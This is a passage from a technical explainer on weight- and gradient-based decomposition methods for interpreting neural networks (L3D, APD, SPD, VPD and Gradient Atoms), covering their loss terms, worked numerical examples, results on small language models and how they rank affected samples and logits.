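With few subnetworks, $k=0.1$ keeps too few coefficients. Five subnetworks and 32 samples give 160 coefficients, of which L3D keeps 16. At least 16 samples therefore get no subnetwork, and L3D rebuilds their gradients as zero. If all 32 gradients had the same length, the error would be 0.71 even if L3D rebuilt the other 16 perfectly. The error is smaller if the gradients rebuilt as zero are short, as they often are when most inputs are zero. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that they should probably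 have used a $k$ of at least 0.2 for one of their toy models, which had five expected subnetworks.

The rule also fixes the average activation fraction. If $P_j$ is the share of samples for which subnetwork $j$ survives the selection, then

$$\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{j=1}^{n_v}P_j=k$$

because both sides count the same surviving coefficients. With $k=0.1$ the average is 0.1 for any network, whether or not its computations are sparse. If 40 of 100 subnetworks are dead, the other 60 must average about 0.17. An average of 0.1 is therefore no evidence that a network uses a tenth of its parts at a time. The differences between subnetworks are more informative, as is the reconstruction error that L3D reaches at a given $k$.

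L3D users have to choose $k$ without knowing how many computations a sample needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) raises this objection to Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), an earlier method that also keeps a preset number of parts. The paper reports that APD recovers the known parts of toy models only within a narrow range of settings, and notes that nobody would usually know the right number for a real network. A poor $k$ may do less damage in L3D than in APD, because the number of parts L3D keeps can vary between samples.

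### Saving memory with low-rank subnetworks

A subnetwork has one entry for every weight L3D decomposes, so 100 full subnetworks would take up 100 times as much memory as those weights, and $V_{in}$ would need the same again. Chrisman and colleagues reduce this cost with a Tucker factorization, which writes a large table of numbers as a small core multiplied by one thin matrix per axis. For an ordinary weight matrix it is

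$$M=U_1\,G\,U_2^\top$$

In the language model they studied, the attention matrices are 256 by 256, and they gave each subnetwork a 25-by-25 core $G$ for each matrix. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are then 256 by 25. The full matrix has 65,536 entries, while the factors have

$$25\times25+2\times(256\times25)=13{,}425$$

or about a fifth as many. Across the four matrices of an attention block, 100 subnetworks need about 5.4 million numbers instead of 26.2 million, and $V_{in}$ saves as much again. With a rank of 1, the factors of one matrix would need only 513 numbers. For a matrix, the core is not strictly necessary, since it could be multiplied into one of the thin matrices, but a Tucker factorization also handles the weights of convolutional networks, which have four axes.

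The factorization also limits a subnetwork's part in each of these matrices to a rank of at most 25. Chrisman and colleagues consider this reasonable because they assume that a computation used by few samples processes fewer features than the whole network does, but they chose the ranks somewhat arbitrarily. The limit probably isn't too tight for individual gradients. Each text position contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient of a weight matrix, so the gradient for one of their 16-token texts has a rank of at most 16. A subnetwork used for many different texts could still need a higher rank.

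The rank limit applies to each matrix separately, and a subnetwork can include parts of all the matrices in the block. One L3D subnetwork can therefore describe a computation that runs through several matrices. In SPD and VPD, each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so describing such a computation requires grouping subcomponents in a later step.

Even with low-rank weight directions, the algorithm as Chrisman and colleagues describe it computes a full gradient for every sample. For a network with 67 million weights, a batch of 32 gradients would contain about 2.1 billion numbers. To limit memory use and computation, they decomposed only one block of each real network, although the method works on any set of weights.

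### What L3D does not require

L3D rebuilds gradients rather than weights, so its subnetworks don't have to add up to the original network, whereas the parts in SPD and VPD do. Each L3D subnetwork is a direction $v$ normalized to length 1, so there is no specific amount of it to subtract from the network. To intervene, Chrisman and colleagues choose a step size $\delta$ and run the network with weights $W_0+\delta v$. In a toy model, a large enough step switches a computation off completely, but they caution that this is harder when the output depends on the weights in a more complicated way. Weights that contribute little to the sampled gradients can be missing from every subnetwork without much increasing the error in the rebuilt gradients.

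The sign of a subnetwork is arbitrary too. Flipping the signs of both a column of $V_{out}$ and the matching row of $V_{in}$ leaves the rebuilt gradient unchanged, and the selection ignores signs. A positive step along a subnetwork may therefore strengthen or weaken a computation, and the only way to find out which is to test it.

L3D also cannot detect a computation that never moves an output towards or away from a reference. The gradient formula makes this precise. For a small step along a direction $v$, the divergence changes at the rate

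$$g_i\cdot v=\big(f(x_i,W_0)-y_r\big)\cdot J_i v$$

$J_i v$ is the resulting change in the output. If this change is orthogonal to the difference between the output and the reference, the rate is zero. A direction that adds the same amount to every logit gives a rate of zero for every reference, which is harmless because it doesn't change the probabilities. It is less harmless when a direction changes the output in a way that ordinary outputs never differ from each other, for instance by producing a combination of values that never occurs in the data. Chrisman and colleagues accept this restriction because they want subnetworks that move outputs within their normal range, but they ask whether the definition is too narrow.

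They also ask what to do about a computation that every output depends on, which they call "scaffolding" for more specific ones. If this computation affects the distance to the reference, it will contribute to nearly every gradient, and its subnetwork would take up one of the few subnetwork slots allowed for each sample. L3D can represent such a subnetwork but has no rule for deciding whether it belongs in the decomposition.

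### Relying on local gradients

Gradients reliably predict the effects of only small changes in the weights, but removing or editing a computation requires larger ones. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, so its output is $w_1w_2x$, and let both weights and the input be 1. The gradient with respect to the weights is $(1,1)$. If both weights fall to 0.5, the gradient predicts that the output will drop from 1 to 0, but it drops only to 0.25. If both fall to −1, the gradient predicts −3, but the output is 1 again. The output did fall at first, as the gradient predicted, but the prediction became less accurate as the weights moved further from their original values.

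Chrisman and colleagues give two examples of local approximations that work well in current networks. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if an activation from one input replaced the corresponding activation from another, and researchers have used it to find activations that affect the output. Steering vectors, which are differences between the activations for two inputs, can guide a model's behaviour even when researchers scale them up beyond the original difference. Both examples make it more plausible that a network responds smoothly to large changes, but they support L3D only indirectly, because they involve activations and a change in the weights affects every input at once. Chrisman and colleagues also changed the weights themselves in toy experiments, which are better evidence, though only for very small networks.

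*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, soon after L3D, shares two of L3D's three authors but is more sceptical of gradients. It says that gradient-based attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. This criticism was aimed at APD, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters to an output. L3D uses gradients to find the directions, and a direction can be useful even if the gradient misjudges the effect of a large step. The criticism is more serious for L3D's rankings of samples, which use gradients to measure importance.

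Chrisman and colleagues also hope that random references will average out irregularities in how the divergence changes with the weights, but this seems doubtful. A different reference changes which output differences the gradient measures, but $J_i$ stays the same because L3D always computes it at $W_0$. More references therefore can't show how the network behaves at other weight settings. Even if L3D reconstructed every gradient perfectly, it could still mispredict the effect of a large step, which only experiments with larger steps can test.

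Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local gradients work because large networks have more weights than they need, which makes them more degenerate. If so, L3D depends on a property of current training methods. A future training method that packed computations more tightly could make gradients less reliable and also make the computations overlap so much that few directions would matter for only some inputs.

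### Extensions and related work

Chrisman and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a network only along chosen subnetworks, such as those involved in flattering the user or refusing requests. The original weights would be frozen, and training would learn only how far to move in each subnetwork's direction. They also proposed replacing the random references with matched pairs of samples that differ in one behaviour, or with two networks' outputs on the same sample, so that L3D searches for the weights responsible for the difference.

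L3D seems to have no published extensions as of October 2026. Other researchers have decomposed gradients in similar ways, most closely in *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which doesn't cite L3D. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, training only 2.2 million added weights. For each pair, Rosser computed the gradient of the ordinary training loss with respect to the added weights. Rosser then learned 500 directions, called atoms, that could rebuild each gradient by combining a few of them.

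Rosser's method differs from L3D mainly in how it prepares the gradients. It uses no reference output, since the training loss compares the model with the desired response. Rosser also compresses the gradients to 6,800 numbers and rescales them so that a step of a given size changes the loss by roughly the same amount in any direction. Rosser argues that without this rescaling, a few directions in which the loss is very sensitive would dominate the decomposition. L3D doesn't rescale gradients this way and could have this problem. Rosser then scales every gradient to length 1 so that samples with long gradients don't count for more.

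Most of the atoms were not clearly meaningful. Rosser measured how similar the gradients of each atom's top 20 documents were, and only 43 of the 500 atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.1. The best atoms corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, more than to subjects such as science or history.

Rosser then moved the weights along five selected atoms, which tests whether local gradients can predict larger changes. Moving the weights one way along one atom raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 0%. Another atom reduced requests for missing input from 50% to 0%. The atom for computer code only reduced its behaviour from 42% to 28%, although Rosser writes that all five atoms suppressed their behaviour to near zero.

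These large effects suggest that directions found from local gradients can remain useful well away from the original weights. But they are the best results from five step sizes in both directions, and behaviours were detected by matching simple text patterns. At large step sizes, the atom for yes-or-no answers made the model incoherent. The similarity score did not predict which atoms would work best, since the bulleted-list atom scored only 0.103. *ELROND* (2026) applies a related idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It decomposes sets of gradients with either principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, or a sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of entries.

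Most research on splitting weights has used methods that don't decompose gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes L3D but extends SPD instead. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention L3D as another parameter decomposition method but build on APD and SPD, which look for parts they can remove without changing the output. They suggest decomposing gradients as future work. Because VPD's parts are also directions in weight space, a researcher could express each training gradient as a combination of them and see which existing parts a training step strengthens or weakens.

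## Decomposing weights by what can be removed

L3D relies on local gradients, but other methods make large changes to the weights during the search, removing parts of the network to see whether the output changes. Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Largely the same researchers introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 and VPD in April 2026.

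### Choosing parts by gradient attribution

In APD, each part $P_c$ is a weight vector of the same length as the network's own vector $\theta^*$. The parts should sum to $\theta^*$, and the network should need as few of them as possible for each input. Each part should be simple, with few layers involved and matrices of low rank. Braun and colleagues derive these requirements from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest. A description of how the network handles an input is short if it lists few parts and each part takes few numbers to write down.

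APD estimates how much each part matters to an input $x$ with an attribution score:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x,\theta^*)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. The dot product uses the gradient to estimate how much that output would change if the part were removed, and the rest of the formula averages over outputs. APD keeps the highest-scoring parts in a batch, using the same batchTopK rule as L3D. For each input, it adds up the kept parts to get a reduced network, runs that network, and adjusts the parts so that its output matches the original network's. Two more loss terms penalise any gap between the sum of all the parts and $\theta^*$, and any part whose matrices have a higher rank than necessary.

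APD found the expected parts in several toy models, but it was impractical for larger models, partly because each part takes as much memory as the whole network.

Another difficulty with APD is choosing how many parts to keep. In one toy model, each of 100 input features was active 1% of the time, so a sample had one active feature on average. When Braun and colleagues kept an average of one part per sample, some parts ended up performing the computations for two features, because some batches averaged more than one active feature per sample. Raising the number to 1.28 mostly prevented this, but APD then used the extra allowance to spread some features' computations over several parts.

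The attribution scores can also be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, and one part supplies the whole score of 10. The softmax gives the first token 99.995% of the attention. The softmax is almost flat at that point, so the gradient predicts that removing the part would lower the token's share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share would actually fall to 50%. The attribution scores also take a lot of computation, because APD computes a separate gradient for every output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs at each position.

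### Why any combination must be removable

If removing several parts at once leaves the output unchanged, the parts may still be needed, because their effects can cancel. Suppose that on some input, part $A$ adds 3 to a logit, part $B$ subtracts 3, and the rest of the network contributes 5, so the logit is 5. Removing both parts leaves it at 5, but removing only $A$ lowers it to 2, removing only $B$ raises it to 8, and removing half of $A$ lowers it to 3.5. The output depends on each part as long as the other is present, so both are needed.

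Braun and colleagues therefore define a part as inactive only if it can be removed wholly or partly, alone or with any other inactive parts, without changing the output. They could not test this directly in APD, so they used the attributions to approximate it. The attributions would work in the example above, since $A$ and $B$ would each score 3, but they fail wherever the gradient is misleading.

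The stricter rule also excludes the useless split mentioned earlier, which has a separate part for each training example. Each part reproduces the output for its example perfectly when all the others are removed, but if some of them remain, their weights add to its own and make the output wrong.

If any combination of unneeded parts can be removed, researchers can also combine explanations of different texts. Suppose parts $A$ and $B$ explain one text, and $B$ and $C$ explain another. A network made of $A$, $B$ and $C$ must then give the right output on both, because $C$ is unneeded on the first text and $A$ is unneeded on the second. If the unneeded parts could only be removed all together, there would be no reason to expect the combined network to work. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build an account of a whole model by combining explanations of single texts.

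All of this assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in weight space. This assumption fits current theories of computation in superposition, and Braun and colleagues found it approximately true of their toy models, but they regard it as an open empirical question for real networks.

### SPD's random ablations

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues changed APD in three ways to deal with its three faults. To save memory, they replaced full weight vectors with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces $uv^\top$ of a single matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can still separate computations in superposition. Each subcomponent also responds to a direction in the activations. Goodfire, the company that released SPD's code, points out that splitting the weights therefore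 implies a way to split the activations too.

To avoid fixing the number of parts in advance, SPD introduced causal importance, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A tiny neural network for each subcomponent predicts $g$ from the dot product of the subcomponent's reading direction with the incoming activations. A penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero, so only subcomponents that the output depends on should keep a high value. One input can then use many more subcomponents than another. Users still have to choose the strength of the penalty, which Bushnaq and colleagues later called one of the most sensitive settings in VPD.

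To replace the attribution scores, SPD actually removes things. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If $g$ is 0, the mask can have any value from 0 to 1. With $g=0.4$ and $r=0.5$, the mask is 0.7, so the subcomponent keeps 70% of its strength. SPD runs the network with all the masked subcomponents and compares its output with the original. If a needed subcomponent has too low an importance, the random masks will keep damaging the output, and training will raise its importance. SPD still uses gradients to adjust the numbers, but it measures the effect of a removal by running the altered network.

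Masks have to be random because there are too many combinations to check. With only 20 unneeded subcomponents, there are about a million ways to keep some and fully remove the rest, and partial removals add more. SPD draws one set of masks per training step and relies on the large number of steps to cover the possibilities. Its loss has four terms: the gap between the summed subcomponents and the original weights, the change in output when all matrices are masked, the change when only one matrix is masked at a time, and the penalty on importance.

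SPD recovered the known parts of every toy model APD had handled, and of some that APD could not. Later work applied SPD to a toy transformer and to a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, but nobody had used it on a whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper that no application of SPD had measured how well the parts hold up under masks chosen to do the most damage, rather than random ones.

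### From random to adversarial masks

Random masks can miss serious problems because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are supposedly unneeded on a text. Half add 0.01 to a logit and half subtract 0.01, so their total effect is zero. Random masks will rarely shift the logit by more than 0.3, but keeping only the subcomponents that add to it shifts it by 5.

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the masks but chooses some of the values of $r$ by gradient ascent. It moves each of these values slightly in the direction that increases the damage to the output, then clips it to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the damage under these masks, while the search for worse masks continues. Bushnaq and colleagues report that without this adversarial training, they could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random, even though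 the masks changed only parts that were supposed not to matter.

The example of 1,000 subcomponents also shows why the adversary needs limits. In a network with superposition, circuits that a text doesn't use still produce faint interference, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. An unrestricted adversary could keep only the interference of one sign, so that it no longer cancels. Nearly every circuit would then count as needed on every text. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch faults that affect many texts without penalising noise specific to one.

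When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same $r$ for a subcomponent on every text in a batch. During training, each place in the batch has its own $r$ values, which carry over when the next batch puts a new text there. The program updates these values only three times per training step, so they are unlikely to become tuned to a particular text.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend this compromise with an example. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would choose masks for subcomponents that matter in biology texts, and those masks would be very unlikely to amplify the noise in an unrelated text by coincidence. A systematic fault in the decomposition could still cause problems across many texts. This defence is reasonable for ordinary editing, but they admit that they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

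### VPD's five loss terms

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Causal importances above zero | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are needed at many positions | 0.0001 |
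| Delta penalty | Weights that the subcomponents fail to account for | 10,000,000 |

The terms are on very different scales, so the sizes of the weights say little about which terms matter most.

The two reconstruction terms make the unneeded subcomponents removable. The random masks keep training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst case at the expense of typical ones. SPD tested one matrix at a time, which required an extra run of the network for every matrix, so VPD applies masks to a random selection of the matrices, from one to all of them.

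The importance term adds up $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent $p$ starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0.4 during training. With $p=2$, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so subcomponents can stay slightly important with little penalty while their roles are still being learned. With $p=0.4$, the same importance adds about 0.40 and an importance of 1 still adds 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

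The frequency term deals with a problem that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in some decompositions. A single subcomponent sometimes took part in two unrelated computations, one when its dot product with the activations was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The importance term gives no reason to separate them. If one computation occurs at 50 positions and the other at a different 50, one shared subcomponent is needed 100 times and two separate ones are needed 50 times each, so the cost is the same. If $n_c$ is the total of $|g|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over a batch, the frequency term is proportional to

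$$\sum_c n_c\log_2(1+n_c)$$

With importances of 1, the penalty is $100\log_2 101\approx 666$ for the shared subcomponent and $2\times50\log_2 51\approx 567$ for the two separate ones together. Splitting now lowers the penalty by about 15%. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that errors in a frequently used part do more damage, so its weights must be specified more precisely. But they found the formula largely by trial and error and don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

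The delta component is whatever the subcomponents leave out of a weight matrix:

$$\Delta=W-\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Including the delta component makes the parts add up exactly to the original matrix at every stage of training. But this component can have any rank, so it could perform much of the network's computation in a form that nobody can interpret. VPD prevents this by fixing the component's causal importance at zero, so the random and adversarial masks can remove any share of it. The delta penalty also shrinks it directly.

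VPD predicts causal importances with a single transformer that takes the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at once. This transformer attends to later positions in the text as well as earlier ones, which makes sense because a computation at one position may matter only for a prediction at a later one. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose.

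They also provide a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components, which the SPD paper left to future work. The method starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges groups, favouring those needed at the same positions, as long as merging shortens the total description. It compares importances only at the same position, so it can miss a mechanism whose pieces act at different positions in a text. They rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents easy enough to interpret individually.

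### Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and computer code. The model is an ordinary transformer with four layers, six attention heads per layer and a maximum text length of 512 tokens. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices (six per layer), which contain about 28 million weights in total. They did not decompose the other 39 million or so weights, which turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into logits.

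VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end (each had an average causal importance above one in a million). The full set contains about 121 million numbers, whereas the same number of APD parts would have contained more than a trillion. An average text position uses 205 subcomponents, while writing out all 24 matrices exactly would take up to 18,432 rank-one pieces. The number used per position ranges from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last. The second layer also has far fewer live subcomponents than any other, with 848 compared with 3,709 in the first.

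The table below shows how well the model works with some of its parts missing, measured by validation loss. This is the average of $-\ln p$ on new text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. All rows except the first leave out the delta component.

| What remains of the model | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
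| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each altered model with earlier stages of the original model's training. With random masks, the loss is 2.84, which the original model reached after 26.9% of its training, so the masked version recovers 26.9% of the pretraining compute. Because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later, a small increase in loss near the end of training corresponds to a large share of the compute. Leaving out only the delta component raises the loss by just 0.01 but reduces the recovered compute by almost 18%.

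When the model keeps only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, its loss rises by 0.23, which makes it as bad as the original model was after an eighth of its training. The supposedly unneeded subcomponents must therefore together contribute a good deal to the model's predictions. This also explains why random masks do less harm, since they leave each unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average. Still, the typical probability of the correct token, taken as a geometric mean, falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%, which seems modest for a model that has lost about 98% of its live subcomponents at each position.

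Bushnaq and colleagues argue that they could easily have improved the lower rows by training on those exact masks. This would not have made the result more faithful to the original network, because training could then produce parts that work only when everything else is missing. That is a good reason not to optimise these figures, but the figures still show that the small set of needed parts does not fully account for what the model does. Adversarial masks do more damage than any mask in the table, especially after a long search.

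Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with earlier work that replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries and recovered 10% of the compute. VPD recovers 8% to 27% with masks on all four layers. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained, and the models differ enormously in size.

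### Comparison with transcoders

A fairer test is to apply competing methods to the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on it. A per-layer transcoder approximates one feedforward layer, while the entries of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. They replaced all four feedforward layers at once and measured how much the model's loss rose for a given number of active parts.

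Counting active parts fairly is difficult because a cross-layer entry writes to several layers and VPD uses two matrices for each feedforward layer. The comparison therefore used three counts: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed layer, and the total number of weights in the active parts. VPD increased loss the least at a given level of sparsity on all three counts.

But VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is closely related to what the test measured, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce the activations at each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders to match the final output too, VPD no longer outperformed them.

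The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. When transcoders replace all four layers, a transcoder can receive either the original model's clean activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. The table shows how much the loss rose for per-layer transcoders trained under each condition. It gives the best result where the training and testing conditions matched, and the range of results where they did not.

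| Method | Tested on clean activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did as well as VPD or better when the test matched their training, but several times worse when it didn't. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the original layers. Transcoders trained to replace one layer at a time were less sensitive to this mismatch. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when used alone and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together.

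Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability partly to its use of pieces of the original matrices and partly to its training on many different partial removals. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each transcoder was trained under only one condition. A transcoder trained on a mixture of clean and faulty activations might also have been more stable.

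## Ranking the samples, tokens and logits a subnetwork affects

Neither L3D nor VPD labels the parts it finds, and a researcher can learn almost nothing about what a subnetwork does from the numbers in it. Researchers usually find out by looking at the inputs where the subnetwork matters most and the outputs it changes. L3D first ranks samples by how much the subnetwork matters to them. Then, for each of the top samples, it ranks the possible outputs by how fast they change when the weights move along the subnetwork.

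### Ranking samples by impact

Chrisman and colleagues call the first score impact. For sample $x_i$, reference output $y_j$ and subnetwork $k$, it is

$$I(x_i,y_j,k)=\big|V_{in,k}\,\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),y_j\big)\big|$$

where $V_{in,k}$ is the subnetwork's row of $V_{in}$. This is the size of the coefficient that L3D uses to rebuild the divergence gradient. The impact score skips the selection of the largest coefficients, so it can rank every sample for every subnetwork. Because each subnetwork has length 1, an impact of 3 means that the subnetwork would add a vector of length 3 to the rebuilt gradient.

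A single reference can give a misleading score. In the two-weight network described earlier, the same sample has the gradient $(4,0)$ with one reference and $(0,-2)$ with another. If L3D had found one subnetwork for each weight, the first would have an impact of 4 with one reference and 0 with the other. Chrisman and colleagues therefore average the impact over $n$ references:

$$I(x_i,k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I(x_i,y_j,k)$$

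With these two references, the averages are 2 for the first subnetwork and 1 for the second. The formula takes absolute values before averaging because values of opposite sign could otherwise cancel. For example, a reference of $(4,1)$ gives the gradient $(-4,0)$, which would cancel $(4,0)$, although the first weight matters just as much in both cases.

Chrisman and colleagues used ten references per sample and ranked 10,000 new texts for a language model and 10,000 new images for an image classifier. If the references are independent, averaging ten reduces the random variation in a score to about a third of that from a single reference. But samples that happened to get unusual references will still be overrepresented at the top of such a long ranking, unless every sample is compared with the same ten. Like the selection rule, the score also favours samples with long gradients, so one sample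 can rank highly for several subnetworks.

### Affected tokens and affected logits

A language model makes a separate prediction at every position in a text, so the ranking picks out positions within texts. Chrisman and colleagues print each top text up to the position where the prediction was most affected, and the last token printed is the affected token. Later text doesn't affect that prediction because the model processes text from left to right. One top text ends in "Ben shook his", and the logit for "head" changes fastest there. Here the affected token is the input token "his", and "head" is an affected logit, one of the possible outputs.

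The affected token may differ from the token that the subnetwork responds to. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed an attention block, which collects information from earlier positions, so changing its weights affects how the model processes all of those positions. A subnetwork could alter the prediction after "his" by changing the information the model takes from "shook". The ranking shows where a prediction changes, but finding the earlier tokens responsible takes further tests. An image classifier makes one prediction per image, so its samples have no affected token.

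The second ranking scores each output $m$ by

$$\left|\frac{d}{d\delta}f_m(x_i,W_0+\delta v_k)\right|_{\delta=0}$$

where $v_k$ is the subnetwork's column of $V_{out}$. This is the rate at which the output changes as the weights start to move along the subnetwork. The formula doesn't involve a reference output. Chrisman and colleagues list the five outputs with the highest scores for each top sample, without the scores themselves.

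### How often L3D keeps a subnetwork

Chrisman and colleagues list each subnetwork's activation fraction, $P_{act}$, beside its top samples. This is the share of samples for which the subnetwork was selected. They decomposed TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on simple children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. The activation fractions range from 0.008 to 0.411, and the selection rule fixes their average at 0.1.

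The activation fraction, which is the share of samples for which L3D keeps a subnetwork, helps readers judge how much the top samples can reveal. Chrisman and colleagues print five texts per subnetwork. If L3D keeps a subnetwork for 41% of samples, those five can easily share a theme that most of the others lack. Even at a fraction of 0.008, L3D keeps the subnetwork for about 80 samples in every 10,000. A list that also included lower-ranked samples would better show what the subnetwork usually does.

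But $P_{act}$ only approximates the share of samples that use a subnetwork, because Chrisman and colleagues take it from the last pass through the training data, in which each sample has one random reference. With a different reference, L3D might have kept other subnetworks for the same sample. The fraction also doesn't distinguish a subnetwork that was barely selected from one that accounted for most of the gradient.

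VPD has a similar statistic, the share of tokens on which a subcomponent is causally important. Its average isn't fixed, so it can reveal subcomponents that the network needs on almost every token. Bushnaq and colleagues found two in one attention layer that are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. A list of top samples would help little here, because almost any text would qualify. They instead calculated how strongly the two subcomponents interact at different distances between tokens, and found that the interaction is strongest at short distances. When they removed one of the two, every head that had attended to recent tokens did so much less, so the pair seems to help the model look back at recent text.

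### Rows and columns that disagree

L3D ranks samples with a row of $V_{in}$ and logits with a column of $V_{out}$, and training doesn't force the two to point the same way. The earlier example of overlapping subnetworks had $v_1=(1,0)$, $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and

$$V_{in}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

There, moving the weights along $v_1$ could still affect a sample whose coefficient for $v_1$ is zero. The reverse can also happen. If a sample's gradient is $(0,4)$, its coefficients are −3 and 5, so $v_1$ has an impact of 3. But the dot product of the gradient with $v_1$ is zero, so moving the weights along $v_1$ has no first-order effect on the divergence. L3D uses $v_1$ only to cancel the part of $5v_2$ that lies along $v_1$.

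Such a sample could appear near the top of the list for $v_1$. The second ranking would still list five affected logits for it, no matter how little they changed, and a reader who saw only the tokens could not tell that anything was wrong.

One alternative is to rank samples by $|g_i\cdot v_k|$, again averaged over references. This uses the same vector as the logit ranking, requires no extra gradients and gives the actual rate at which the divergence changes. But overlapping subnetworks would share many of their top samples. For the gradient $5v_2=(3,4)$, $v_1$ scores 3, although $v_2$ alone explains the gradient. The rows of $V_{in}$ are better for deciding which subnetwork accounts for a gradient, while the columns of $V_{out}$ are better for predicting the effect of changing the weights. Chrisman and colleagues don't report how closely the rows and columns match in their real networks,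 so it is unclear how often the choice would change the lists.

### An example with three logits

The two rankings can disagree even when the row and column match, because a change in a logit doesn't always affect the divergence. Suppose that a model chooses among three tokens, with probabilities $p=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$, and that the reference output is $r=(0.1,0.1,0.8)$. Chrisman and colleagues don't specify the direction in which they compute the KL divergence. This example uses the divergence from the reference to the output, $D(r\,\|\,p)$, because its gradient with respect to the logits $z$ is simple:

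$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}=p-r=(0.6,\,0.1,\,-0.7)$$

The model gives the first token a much higher probability than the reference does, so raising the first logit moves the output further from the reference. Raising the third logit moves it closer. A subnetwork's effect on the divergence is the dot product of the gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits and the rates at which the subnetwork changes those logits. The table compares three possible subnetworks.

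| Rates of change of the three logits | Rate of change of the divergence | Largest logit change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The largest logit change is the same in every row, but the effect on the divergence ranges from 0.6 to zero. The last subnetwork raises all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The logit ranking would still score each of the last subnetwork's three outputs as high as the first subnetwork's only affected output.

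### Why improbable tokens appear

An improbable token can reach the top of the list. Suppose the example has a fourth token, to which both the output and the reference give a probability of 0.0001, ignoring the tiny adjustment to the other probabilities. Its entry in the gradient is then zero. A subnetwork that changes the four logits at rates of $(1,0,0,3)$ still changes the divergence at a rate of 0.6, all of it from the first token, but the logit ranking puts the fourth token first.

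A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are improbable at any given position. TinyStories-8M computes all their logits from a vector of only 256 numbers, so a change that raises one logit will also shift many others. L3D does little to prevent these side effects because improbable tokens contribute very little to the gradients it reconstructs. With so many tokens, some will probably have large logit changes by chance.

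This could explain why the list for "Ben shook his" continues after "head" with "izing", "Warning" and "iated" instead of more sensible words like "hand" or "fist". This explanation is an inference from the formulas, not one that Chrisman and colleagues offer.

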